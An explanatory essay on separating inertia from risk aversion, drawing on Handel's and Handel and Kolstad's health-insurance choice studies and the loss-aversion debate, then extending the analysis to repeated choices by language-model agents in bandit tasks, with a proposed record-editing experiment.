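|---|---|---|
| Have full insurance | 50% | 50% |
| Have the same plan as one year earlier | 82% | 82% |
| Have the same plan as two years earlier | 82% | 70% |
| Take full insurance in year 3, after full insurance in year 1 and the cheap plan in year 2 | 50% | 18% |
| Take full insurance the year after a law made everyone take it | 50% | 82% |

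No amount of data from two successive years could distinguish the towns. A third year of data can here, but only because the example is so simple. If tastes in town A changed slowly as people aged or fell ill, choices made further apart in time would match less often there too.

The distinction matters because, as the last row shows, a single year of compulsory insurance would have a lasting effect in town B, where nobody has a strong preference about risk, but none in town A, where everyone does.

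### The unobserved first choice

Records usually begin long after people made their first choice, which Heckman called the problem of initial conditions. In town A, 90% of the people with full insurance in the first recorded year prefer it. If a researcher with two years of data assumes that the first recorded choice is unrelated to taste, taste can't explain why that choice predicts the next one, and the researcher would have to attribute the whole connection to habit.

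The opposite assumption is just as risky. In town B, a researcher who treated each person's first recorded choice as evidence of their attitude to risk would wrongly conclude that some people are cautious and others bold.

Data on choices that people clearly made afresh would help separate inertia from risk aversion, but such choices are rare in field data. A survey by Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, cited in Handel's (2011) *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, describes this rarity as a central obstacle to measuring switching costs. Handel uses data from a firm that made all its employees choose again.

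### A firm that forced an active choice

The firm had about 9,000 employees, and Handel had six years of their insurance choices and medical bills. Partway through, the firm replaced its health plans and required everyone to choose from a new menu with no default. It sent reminders by post and email, and only about 0.6% of employees failed to choose. In later years, employees who did nothing kept the plan they had.

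Three of the new plans covered the same treatments from the same doctors and differed only in their financial terms, so choosing between them was much like choosing between gambles. For a single employee, the deductible (the amount a person pays before the insurer starts to share the cost) was $250, $500 or $1,200. The $250 plan had the highest premium and gave the most protection.

A year after the forced choice, the premiums changed sharply. For the highest-paid families, the $250 plan became $2,580 more expensive relative to the $500 plan. Existing employees hardly reacted, but new employees, who had no plan to fall back on, chose very differently:

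| Employees | Chose the $250 plan | Chose the $500 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Joined in the year of the forced choice, at the old prices | 21% | 23% |
| The same group a year later, at the new prices | 20% | 26% |
| Joined a year later, at the new prices | 11% | 43% |

The two groups were similar in age, income and sex, and each had more than 1,200 people in the second year. Lasting differences in taste are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, which looks like true state dependence.

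For some employees, the new prices made the $250 plan worse than the $500 plan whatever their medical bills turned out to be. Of the 559 people in this position, 498 (89%) stayed in the $250 plan. Staying cost them at least $374 each on average. A year later, 378 of the 504 who were still at the firm had the $250 plan. Risk aversion can't explain this, because even the most cautious person should prefer a plan that always costs less.

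The people who left the inferior plan were also more likely to change their dental plan that year (14.1%, compared with 4.3% of those who stayed). Many of those who stayed may not have looked at their options.

### Estimating switching costs and risk aversion together

To measure how much inertia and risk aversion each contributed, Handel fitted a joint model to three years of choices by 2,023 employees. If a family's share of its medical bills turns out to be m, the model gives it consumption of

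x = W − P − m + ηS

where W is the family's wealth and P is the premium. S is 1 for the plan the family already has and 0 for any other, so η is the advantage of the current plan in dollars. In the year of the forced choice, S is 0 for every plan. The full model also includes a dislike of the $1,200 plan's special savings account, an extra preference for the $250 plan among families with very high medical costs, and random variation.

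The utility of consumption is

u(x) = −(1/γ)·exp(−γx)

With this function, Pratt's measure of curvature equals γ at every level of wealth. A higher γ means more risk aversion. The family chooses the plan with the highest expected utility over the medical costs it might face.

The switching cost η corresponds to φ/β in the earlier models, because both express the pull of the last choice in units of payoff. Different parts of the data identify each quantity:

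| Quantity | What identifies it | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Health risk | Past diagnoses and medical bills | Families expect the costs that the model predicts for them |
| Risk aversion γ | Choices between the $250 and $500 plans when everyone had to choose | The old plan did not influence the new choice |
| Dislike of the savings account | Avoidance of the $1,200 plan beyond what its financial terms explain | This avoidance has nothing to do with risk |
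| Switching cost η | Weak response to the new prices in the next two years | Attitudes to risk stayed the same |

The average switching cost was $2,032, with a standard deviation of $446 across employees. This is large compared with the roughly $4,500 employees spent each year on premiums and medical bills. The average switching cost was $551 lower for employees who used a tax-free account for medical expenses, which they had to sign up for again every year. In four alternative versions of the model, the average ranged from $1,886 to $2,087.

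Risk aversion was moderate. Handel reports that the average employee would accept a 50/50 gamble between winning $100 and losing up to $94.60, though his coefficient (γ = 0.000422) implies about $96. For a chance to win $1,000, the same coefficient implies a maximum loss of about $700.

The weakest assumption is probably that habit did not affect the forced choice. Forcing a choice removed the default, but people may still have looked for the plan most like their old one. Among employees who moved from the firm's old plan of this type to one of the three new ones, 64% chose the $250 plan, compared with 35% of new employees who chose one of the three that year. The firm had wanted to move people to plans that covered less of their medical costs, so the old plan was probably closest to the $250 one. But new employees were also younger, with an average age of 33, and probably healthier, which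 would give them less reason to buy full cover. If habit did affect the forced choice, the estimate of γ is too high.

### What happens when a model leaves out inertia

Suppose full cover costs an employee $1,000 a year more in premiums and saves $600 in medical bills on average. An employee who keeps it seems willing to pay at least $400 a year to avoid risk, but even a risk-neutral employee would keep it if switching felt as bad as losing $2,032. Reluctance to switch can also make an employee who starts on the cheaper plan look risk seeking, if they stay on it after the extra premium for full cover falls below the average savings.

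At the firm Handel studied, 1,328 of the 2,023 employees started on the $250 plan, so ignoring inertia would probably have made them look more risk-averse than they were. No degree of risk aversion could explain why people stayed in the inferior plan, so a model without inertia would have to treat their choices as random.

Handel cites a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea which found that changing the default strongly affected how employees of a large firm saved for retirement. Someone who stays in a cautious default fund may look risk averse, but might also have stayed in a share fund if that had been the default.

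### Mistaken beliefs and hassle costs

In *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, Handel and Kolstad (2013) estimated how much inertia and other influences distort measured risk aversion. They studied a firm with about 55,000 employees in the United States, who mainly chose between two health plans. One had no premium and no deductible. The other had a deductible of $3,750 for a family, but the firm paid $3,750 into the family's health savings account. A family with no medical bills would gain $3,750 by choosing the high-deductible plan, while one with very large bills would lose $2,500. Both plans gave access to the same doctors and treatments.

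If employees had contributed about half the maximum to their savings accounts, which is close to what savers did, 60% would have been better off with the high-deductible plan in 2011. Only 11% chose it. Taken at face value, this suggests strong risk aversion, which seems odd when half of the employees earned at least $125,000 a year.

Handel and Kolstad fitted a model with only health risk and risk aversion, then added inertia, which they identified by comparing new employees with existing ones. They also surveyed employees about what they knew and added the answers to the model. The table shows the largest loss an average employee would accept in a 50/50 gamble to win $1,000. The last column shows the estimated harm from the extra risk if everyone had to take the high-deductible plan.

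| Model | Largest acceptable loss | γ | Average harm from risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health risk and risk aversion | $367 | 0.0016 | $511 |
| With inertia | $812 | about 0.00023 | $148 |
| With inertia, information and hassle | $913 | about 0.0001 | $62 |

The last two values of γ follow from the acceptable losses. Adding inertia alone cuts the estimate of γ by a factor of about seven. The employees in the final model are close to risk neutral. A risk-neutral employee's acceptable loss would be $1,000.

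Much of the remaining apparent caution came from mistaken beliefs. About 20% of employees wrongly thought that the plan without a deductible gave access to more doctors or treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. On average, the misinformed employees gave up $2,267 more than correctly informed employees to avoid the high-deductible plan. People also expected that plan to involve more paperwork, and the typical employee gave up $119 to avoid each extra hour of it.

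These survey results may be biased because Handel and Kolstad asked their questions shortly after employees had chosen. Some people may have learned about a plan because they had picked it, or given answers that justified their choice. Handel and Kolstad think this had little effect, partly because people with the more popular plan tended to say they weren't sure rather than give wrong answers in its favour. Inertia and ignorance also overlap, since a person who knows little about the other plan has less reason to switch. How much each contributes is therefore less certain than the finding that both can be mistaken for risk aversion.

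Handel and Kolstad warn that the error could be in the opposite direction in other settings. If people wrongly believed the riskier plan gave access to better doctors, a model that left out this belief would underestimate their risk aversion.

### Inertia and loss aversion

Psychologists have used loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, to explain why people ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for it, why they keep their current plan, and why they refuse slightly favourable bets. David Gal argued in *A Psychological Law of Inertia and the Illusion of Loss Aversion* (2006) that inertia explains much of this behaviour. In each case, the person can avoid a loss by doing nothing, and people without a clear preference tend to do nothing. For example, most people would not bother to swap a quarter minted in one American city for one minted in another, though they would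 lose nothing by swapping.

Loss aversion and inertia can each explain why someone refuses a 50/50 bet to win $110 or lose $100. If losses count double, the bet is worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 200 = −$45. A person who weighs gains and losses equally would value it at +$5, but would still refuse if taking any action felt as bad as losing $10.

The two people react differently when the bet changes. If the bet is the default and declining it takes effort, the inertial person will keep it, while the loss-averse person will pay to get out of it. The loss-averse person will pay only up to $22.50, because the payment is itself a loss and counts double. If declining is the default and the stakes are ten times larger, the loss-averse person will still refuse, but the inertial person will accept, because the average gain is now $50 and the cost of acting is still $10.

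Eyal Ert and Ido Erev's experiments give each side some support. In *On the Descriptive Value of Loss Aversion in Decisions under Risk* (2013), they report that people behave more as loss aversion predicts when the safe option is the status quo, as Gal would expect. But people also do so when the stakes are high, which a fixed reluctance to act can't explain.

Gal and Derek Rucker criticized loss aversion again in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), arguing that losses do not generally have more impact than gains. Itamar Simonson and Ran Kivetz replied by defending a more limited version of loss aversion that depends on the circumstances. In *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020), Kellen Mrkva and colleagues tested 17,720 people in five samples. People with more relevant knowledge and experience were less loss averse, but still loss averse on average.

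*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), by Alexander Brown and colleagues, puts the average weight on losses at about 1.96 times the weight on gains. This makes it hard to dismiss loss aversion altogether. But in studies where participants refused a bet by doing nothing, the estimates could include some inertia, which averaging would not remove.

Loss aversion might explain some of the puzzling behaviour at the firm Handel studied. Suppose switching from the $250 plan to the $500 plan saves an employee $1,400 in premiums and adds at most $1,000 to their medical costs, so they can't end up worse off overall. An employee who expects high medical costs, judges the two changes separately and counts losses double would still stay, because the $1,000 loss would count as $2,000 against a gain of $1,400. New employees have no current plan to compare with, so they would not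 see the higher medical costs as a loss. The evidence that rules out risk aversion therefore doesn't rule out this kind of loss aversion. The link with dental plans fits inattention better, because someone who hasn't looked at the options will tend to leave both their medical and dental plans unchanged.

### Is a switching cost a preference?

A switching cost of $2,032 means that another plan would have to be $2,032 better than the employee's current one before the employee switched. Part of that amount may reflect real burdens, such as the time needed to compare plans and fill in forms. But an employee who wrongly assumes that prices haven't changed may ignore a large saving to avoid a few minutes' work. The estimated switching cost would then be far greater than the effort of switching.

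Handel considers several possible causes of inertia but can't measure them separately. Pure inattention is unlikely to be the main one. If people stayed only because they never checked, the switching cost should grow in proportion to the money at stake, but families had about three times as much at stake as single employees and a basic switching cost only 1.4 times as high ($2,480 compared with $1,729).

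The cause of a switching cost matters when someone wants to help people choose better. If the cost reflects real effort, it is like any other preference, and reducing it benefits people directly. If it comes from habit or a false belief, it affects their welfare only through the plans they end up with. Handel therefore calculated the effect of cutting switching costs by three-quarters under different assumptions about how much of the cost is real.

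If prices stayed fixed, the cut would make employees better off by about $105 a year each, because they would choose better plans. But healthier employees would leave the $250 plan, and its premium would rise to cover the sicker people who remained. Once prices adjusted, employees would be worse off by an average of $115 a year if none of the switching cost was real, $90 if a quarter of it was, and $13 if all of it was. The published version of the study, *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013), likewise concludes that helping individuals choose better can leave them worse off as a group.

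A similar disagreement surrounds Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. According to *When Less is More*, Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber found that many older people choose drug plans that don't serve their interests, but later work showed that this conclusion depends on how researchers treat plan features missing from their data. People who seem to be making a mistake may value one of those features. Missing features are less of a concern at Handel's firm, where the $250 and $500 plans offered the same treatments from the same doctors.

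## Repetition in the choices of language-model agents

Field data usually begin after people have made their first choice, but an experimenter can record every choice a language-model agent makes. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. To use it as an agent, an experimenter prompts it with the task and a record of earlier rounds, adds its answer and the payoff to the record, and prompts it again. The model does not change between rounds, so earlier choices can affect later ones only through this record.

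In an experiment reported in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only that it was done. Its later answers were spread across all ten, so it had not stored a choice. When the prompt stated a secret choice, the model assigned about 99.9% of its answer probability to that option. After the model had named an option itself, it later preferred that option about 99% of the time.

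Repetition could come from this record, from a preference for the first-listed option, from the way software turns probabilities into an answer, or from training. The evidence is strongest for the record and weakest for training.

### Earlier choices in the record

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, as agents that call software tools. Each record contained a failed call followed by its error message. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it, although the error message should have made the model less likely to repeat the call.

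To find out why, Gumaan kept the call and changed the reported outcome. Even when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, the model became much more likely to repeat the call. The call's presence in the record accounted for 83% of the overall effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. This repetition is close to what φ describes, a pull towards the last choice that hardly depends on its outcome. But a tool call is a long string to copy, while a choice between two options can be a single letter. The effect of the call's presence was also weaker in the larger models.

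In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that repetition differed with model size in a ten-option bandit task. They wrote records of random play in which the last action appeared up to 100 times in a row, then asked Google's Gemma 2 models for the next choice. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even if its rewards had been low. The model with 27 billion did so 14% of the time and mostly chose the action with the best rewards so far. The larger model's choices also became less certain as the repetitions increased, whereas a choice trace would have made them more certain.

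Larger models can still favor an answer they have already given. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then showed it advice attributed to another model and let it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when "xx" replaced that answer. When it could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed it. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

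Copying alone doesn't explain this. In another task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced its correct answer in the record with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time. Knowing the right answer can therefore outweigh the record. A bandit task has no known right answer at the start, so the record may have more influence there.

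### Position and decoding

At the first choice, the model has no earlier choices to repeat, so its answer depends on any existing bias toward a label or a position in the list. Decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text, can then make even a slight bias determine every answer.

Suppose a model gives option X a probability of 55% and option Y 45%. The software divides the log-odds by a setting called temperature before drawing an answer. At a temperature of 1 it draws X 55% of the time, and at 2 it draws X 52.5% of the time. At 0 it always picks X, the more likely option. Another setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If top-p is 0.5, that set contains only X, so the answer is always X.

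This also makes fresh starts less useful. Restarting a model 130 times at a temperature of 0 should give the same first answer every time, which amounts to one observation. Gumaan ran into a version of this problem. Deleting the failed call and letting the agent try again multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because it restored the prompt that had produced the failure. If the software shows the model's probabilities, an experimenter can read them directly instead of counting answers.

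### The role of training

Training may teach models to repeat choices that have been rewarded so far, but the evidence is mixed. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models on bandit tasks by imitation of expert play and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Both methods improved the models' results, but the paper describes an "emergent exploitation bias".

In the experiments of Schmied and colleagues, by contrast, reinforcement learning made the Gemma 2 models explore more. Before this training, the two larger models tried about 65% of the ten options in 50 rounds when they reasoned in writing first, and all the models tried only about 25% when they didn't. Schmied and colleagues suspect that models pick up the habit of copying frequent actions in the earlier stage of training, when they learn to imitate text. These experiments don't show that training causes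 repetition in any commercial model, so that explanation remains a conjecture.

### Two planets with equal payoffs

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model. The prompt described a space explorer looking for gold on Planet X or Planet Y and listed what each earlier trip had found. The model could answer with only one token, so it could not reason in writing. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trips. In one condition, both planets had gold 25% of the time. In the other, X had gold 75% of the time and Y 25%. Wang and colleagues used four decoding settings, from strict (temperature 0, top-p 0.5) to exploratory (temperature 2, top-p 1).

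When the planets were equally good, the models still almost always started with X, and in most runs they then settled on one planet. The table shows the results under strict decoding.

| Model | Switched after a loss | Runs with at least 80% of choices on one planet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 90% |

The models almost never switched after a win. This repetition did not lower the number of trips on which they could expect to find gold here, because that number averages 25 for every sequence of choices.

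Decoding is not the main reason for the repetition. Two of the four settings had a top-p of 0.5, which makes a two-option answer almost deterministic even at a temperature of 1. But when temperature and top-p were both 1, so that answers were sampled from the model's own probabilities, the models still stayed after at least 96% of losses once a warm-up period had passed. At a temperature of 2, DeepSeek stayed after 85% of losses. That temperature halves the log-odds, which would reduce a 97% chance of staying to 85%, so it may have only added noise to the same preference.

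In the unequal condition, the models chose X 95% to 98% of the time under strict decoding. GPT-4.1 found gold on about 73 trips and Gemini on about 74, while always choosing X would give 75 on average. Wang and colleagues call this rigid because the models rarely checked Y again, but more checking would have gained them little. X, the better planet, was also the one the models tended to choose first, so the result doesn't show that they would abandon a poor first choice.

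X also came first in the prompt that Wang and colleagues print, so the models may have favoured either the position or the letter. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the percentages may not hold for current models, particularly when they can reason before answering.

### Greedy choice or perseveration

Wang and colleagues fitted the simple learning model with a softmax rule and no perseveration term. For the equal planets, the average learning rate was between 0.09 and 0.22, depending on the model and setting. The average β was always above 4.998, just below the fit's upper limit of 5. They describe this as "genuine over-determinism" and say that the limit did not distort the result. They later concede that adding perseveration may show whether the high β is genuine or a sign that the fitted model is wrong.

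The limit affects the estimate. If the fit counts gold as 1 and no gold as 0, as the reported totals suggest, a planet with gold a quarter of the time is worth about 0.25. A planet the agent has never visited keeps its starting value of 0. At β = 5, the log-odds of staying are then 1.25, which gives a probability of 78%. To stay 97% of the time, the agent needs log-odds of about 3.5, which would take either a β of about 14 or a φ of about 2.2 with β at 5. The fit excluded both possibilities, so its β shows that the choices were very consistent but doesn't explain why they were.

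A learner with a very high β could produce most of these results without perseverating. For example, a greedy learner always takes the planet with the higher estimate and chooses at random when the estimates are tied. Both estimates start at 0, so after first visiting X, it chooses at random until it finds gold. That planet's estimate then stays above 0, and the learner never leaves. The table compares this learner with an agent that also starts with X but learns nothing and repeats its last choice 97% of the time.

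| Agent | Switches after a loss | Runs with at least 80% of choices on one planet | Choices of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy learner, no stickiness | 2% | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| Sticky agent, no learning | 3% | 30% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5, strict decoding | 3% | 95% | 61% |

The sticky agent switches throughout the run, so it rarely gives 80% of its choices to one planet. Gemini must have switched mostly in the early rounds, as the greedy learner does. This counts against plain stickiness as the only cause, but a choice trace could also concentrate switches early, because its effect grows as choices accumulate. After the warm-up, the greedy learner would hardly ever switch, but about a third of the Gemini and DeepSeek runs still contained at least one switch.

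The rounds before the first gold, and long losing streaks later on, could help distinguish the greedy learner from the trace. Before the first gold, the greedy learner has no preference and should leave after half of its losses, while an agent with a trace already tends to stay. In a long streak, with α = 0.2, ten losses in a row reduce an estimate of 0.25 to about 0.03. Even a learner with β = 14 would then stay only 59% of the time if the other planet's estimate was 0, whereas a trace would keep the agent where it was. Ten trips in a row to one planet find nothing about 6% of the time, so 200 runs should contain many such streaks. Wang and colleagues have published the data from each run, so others could check this.

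Greedy choice can look like a risk attitude too. Suppose the greedy learner chooses between the sure 5 and the gamble between 0 and 10, again with both estimates starting at 0. If it tries the sure 5 first, it chooses the sure 5 every time after that. If it tries the gamble first, it settles on the gamble in two-thirds of runs and on the sure 5 in the rest. When half the runs start with each option, the learner settles on the sure 5 in two-thirds of all runs, which makes it look risk averse although it is risk neutral.

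In an earlier study, *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had the model Claude v1.3 choose between slot machines with random letters as names, listed in random order. They estimated its learning rates as 0.87 for α+ and 0.10 for α−. An agent with these rates would value the gamble between 0 and 10 at about 9 points, which would make it strongly risk seeking. But the fitted models had no perseveration term, and leaving it out can make α+ look higher than α−, so the difference may partly reflect perseveration.

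In another version, the record said that "someone else" had played some of the rounds, and the asymmetry disappeared for those rounds. The model may have learned differently from its own choices, but a tendency to repeat only its own choices could produce the same result, because it would have nothing to repeat from someone else's rounds. Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to earn as much reward as possible in these tasks, and found the same asymmetry. A model can therefore acquire this pattern without imitating human text, whichever of the two processes causes it.

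### Cards, bets and changing rules

Other tasks give less direct evidence of repetition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared 360 people with five models, also now superseded: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They rotated the order of the options so that a preference for one position could not produce a preference for one option.

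All five language models outperformed people on an 80-round version of the Iowa Gambling Task, and four of them also had higher fitted loss aversion than people. But Li and colleagues used the kind of single-number model that gave much higher estimates of loss aversion in the study by Worthy and colleagues. Repetition may therefore account for some of the language models' loss aversion too.

The Cambridge Gambling Task measures attitudes to risk when the odds are known. A player sees ten red and blue boxes, guesses the colour of the box that hides a coin, and bets between 5% and 95% of their current score. People bet more when the odds were better, but the language models changed their bets much less. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% whatever the odds, and GPT-4o usually bet less than 50%.

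A steady bet of 90% is close to what a risk-neutral player would do, since the guess is favourable in every round. A steady bet of a little under 50% is harder to explain as a risk attitude. A risk-averse player with logarithmic utility, for example, would bet 20% of their score with six boxes of one colour and 80% with nine. The prompt showed the models their earlier choices, so GPT-4o may have been repeating the size of its last bet. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and a fixed rule of betting moderately would produce the same pattern of bets.

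In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning after eight correct matches in a row. A perseverative error here means following the old rule after it has changed. Except for DeepSeek-R1, the language models made more perseverative errors than other errors, and people did the opposite. This is weak evidence of perseveration. Even a perfect player usually makes one perseverative error after each change, because only that error reveals that the rule has changed. The four models also got more matches right than people did, so their mix of errors probably reflects how few other mistakes they made.

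### Predicting choices and making them

Centaur is a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments to predict what people do. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could also make humanlike choices of its own. They compared it with a rule that repeats the last choice with a fixed probability and ignores payoffs.

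In one task, two options paid 80% and 20% of the time, and these rates swapped after 50 rounds. The repetition rule, which copies the last choice, predicted a simulated learner's choices reasonably well because the learner repeated most of them. But when the rule made its own choices, it didn't adapt to the swap, because it had only its own earlier choices to copy. In a prediction test, copying the last choice usually works because the player being predicted has already adapted.

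Centaur had a milder form of the same problem. It predicted the simulated learner's choices better than its base model, Llama 3.1, but when it played alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap and in some runs stayed with the first option throughout. Llama adapted more like the learner. Training on human choices may have taught Centaur to rely too much on past choices, but in other runs it chose each option about half the time, which looks more like noise than perseveration.

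The fine-tuned language model in Xie's simulations also relied too much on past choices when predicting the next one. One test used agents whose choices depended only on rewards, and replaced each agent's rewards with another agent's. This cut the typical probability of the actual next choice from 70% to 9% under the agents' true choice rule, but only from 68% to 56% in the language model's predictions. Networks that saw no rewards still predicted these agents' choices better than a simple repetition rule did.

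### Editing the record of choices

Xie kept the choices and changed the rewards. Keeping every payoff and changing only the recorded choices would test for perseveration more directly. This is hard to do with people because they remember what they chose, but a language model has only the record. Kumaran and colleagues made such an edit with factual questions. None of the studies described here does so with gambles or bandit tasks, so the following design is a proposal.

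Editing the record of an agent's past choices has to leave the evidence about payoffs unchanged. If the record shows that the agent visited X and found nothing, changing X to Y also makes Y look worse and X look better. This problem doesn't arise when the odds are stated and the agent gets no feedback, because its past choices then carry no information about payoffs. When the agent has to learn the odds, the record can list the payoffs of both options in every round and mark the one the agent chose, so that the experimenter can move the mark without changing the payoffs.

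As with forced choices, the log-odds of a safe choice under the two records then give φ and the pull towards safety. Unlike a forced choice, the edited choice appears in the record as one the agent made freely. The experimenter can also give both records to exactly the same model, with no learning or fatigue in between.

Editing older rounds would show how long a choice keeps affecting later ones. With a choice trace and τ = 0.3, changing the last choice shifts the log-odds by 0.6φ, changing the one before it by 0.42φ, and changing the one before that by 0.29φ.

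A further version could attribute the same choices to another player, as Schubert and colleagues did. If the model still followed them, it would be copying the record rather than sticking to its own choices. If the model has to learn the odds, confirmation bias could also make it respond to the edit, because moving the mark changes which payoffs support its choice. Stating the odds avoids this.

Some responses to the edit would be hard to interpret. A model that reads a record of sixteen safe choices may infer that the user wants it to be cautious, and the test would count this as perseveration. The edited record may also contain choices the model would almost never make, so its response might not reflect how it normally plays. Editing only rounds in which the model was nearly indifferent would reduce this problem. If the record includes the model's written reasons for its choices, the experimenter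 would also have to remove or rewrite them, because an explanation that favours the gamble would contradict an edited record of a safe choice.
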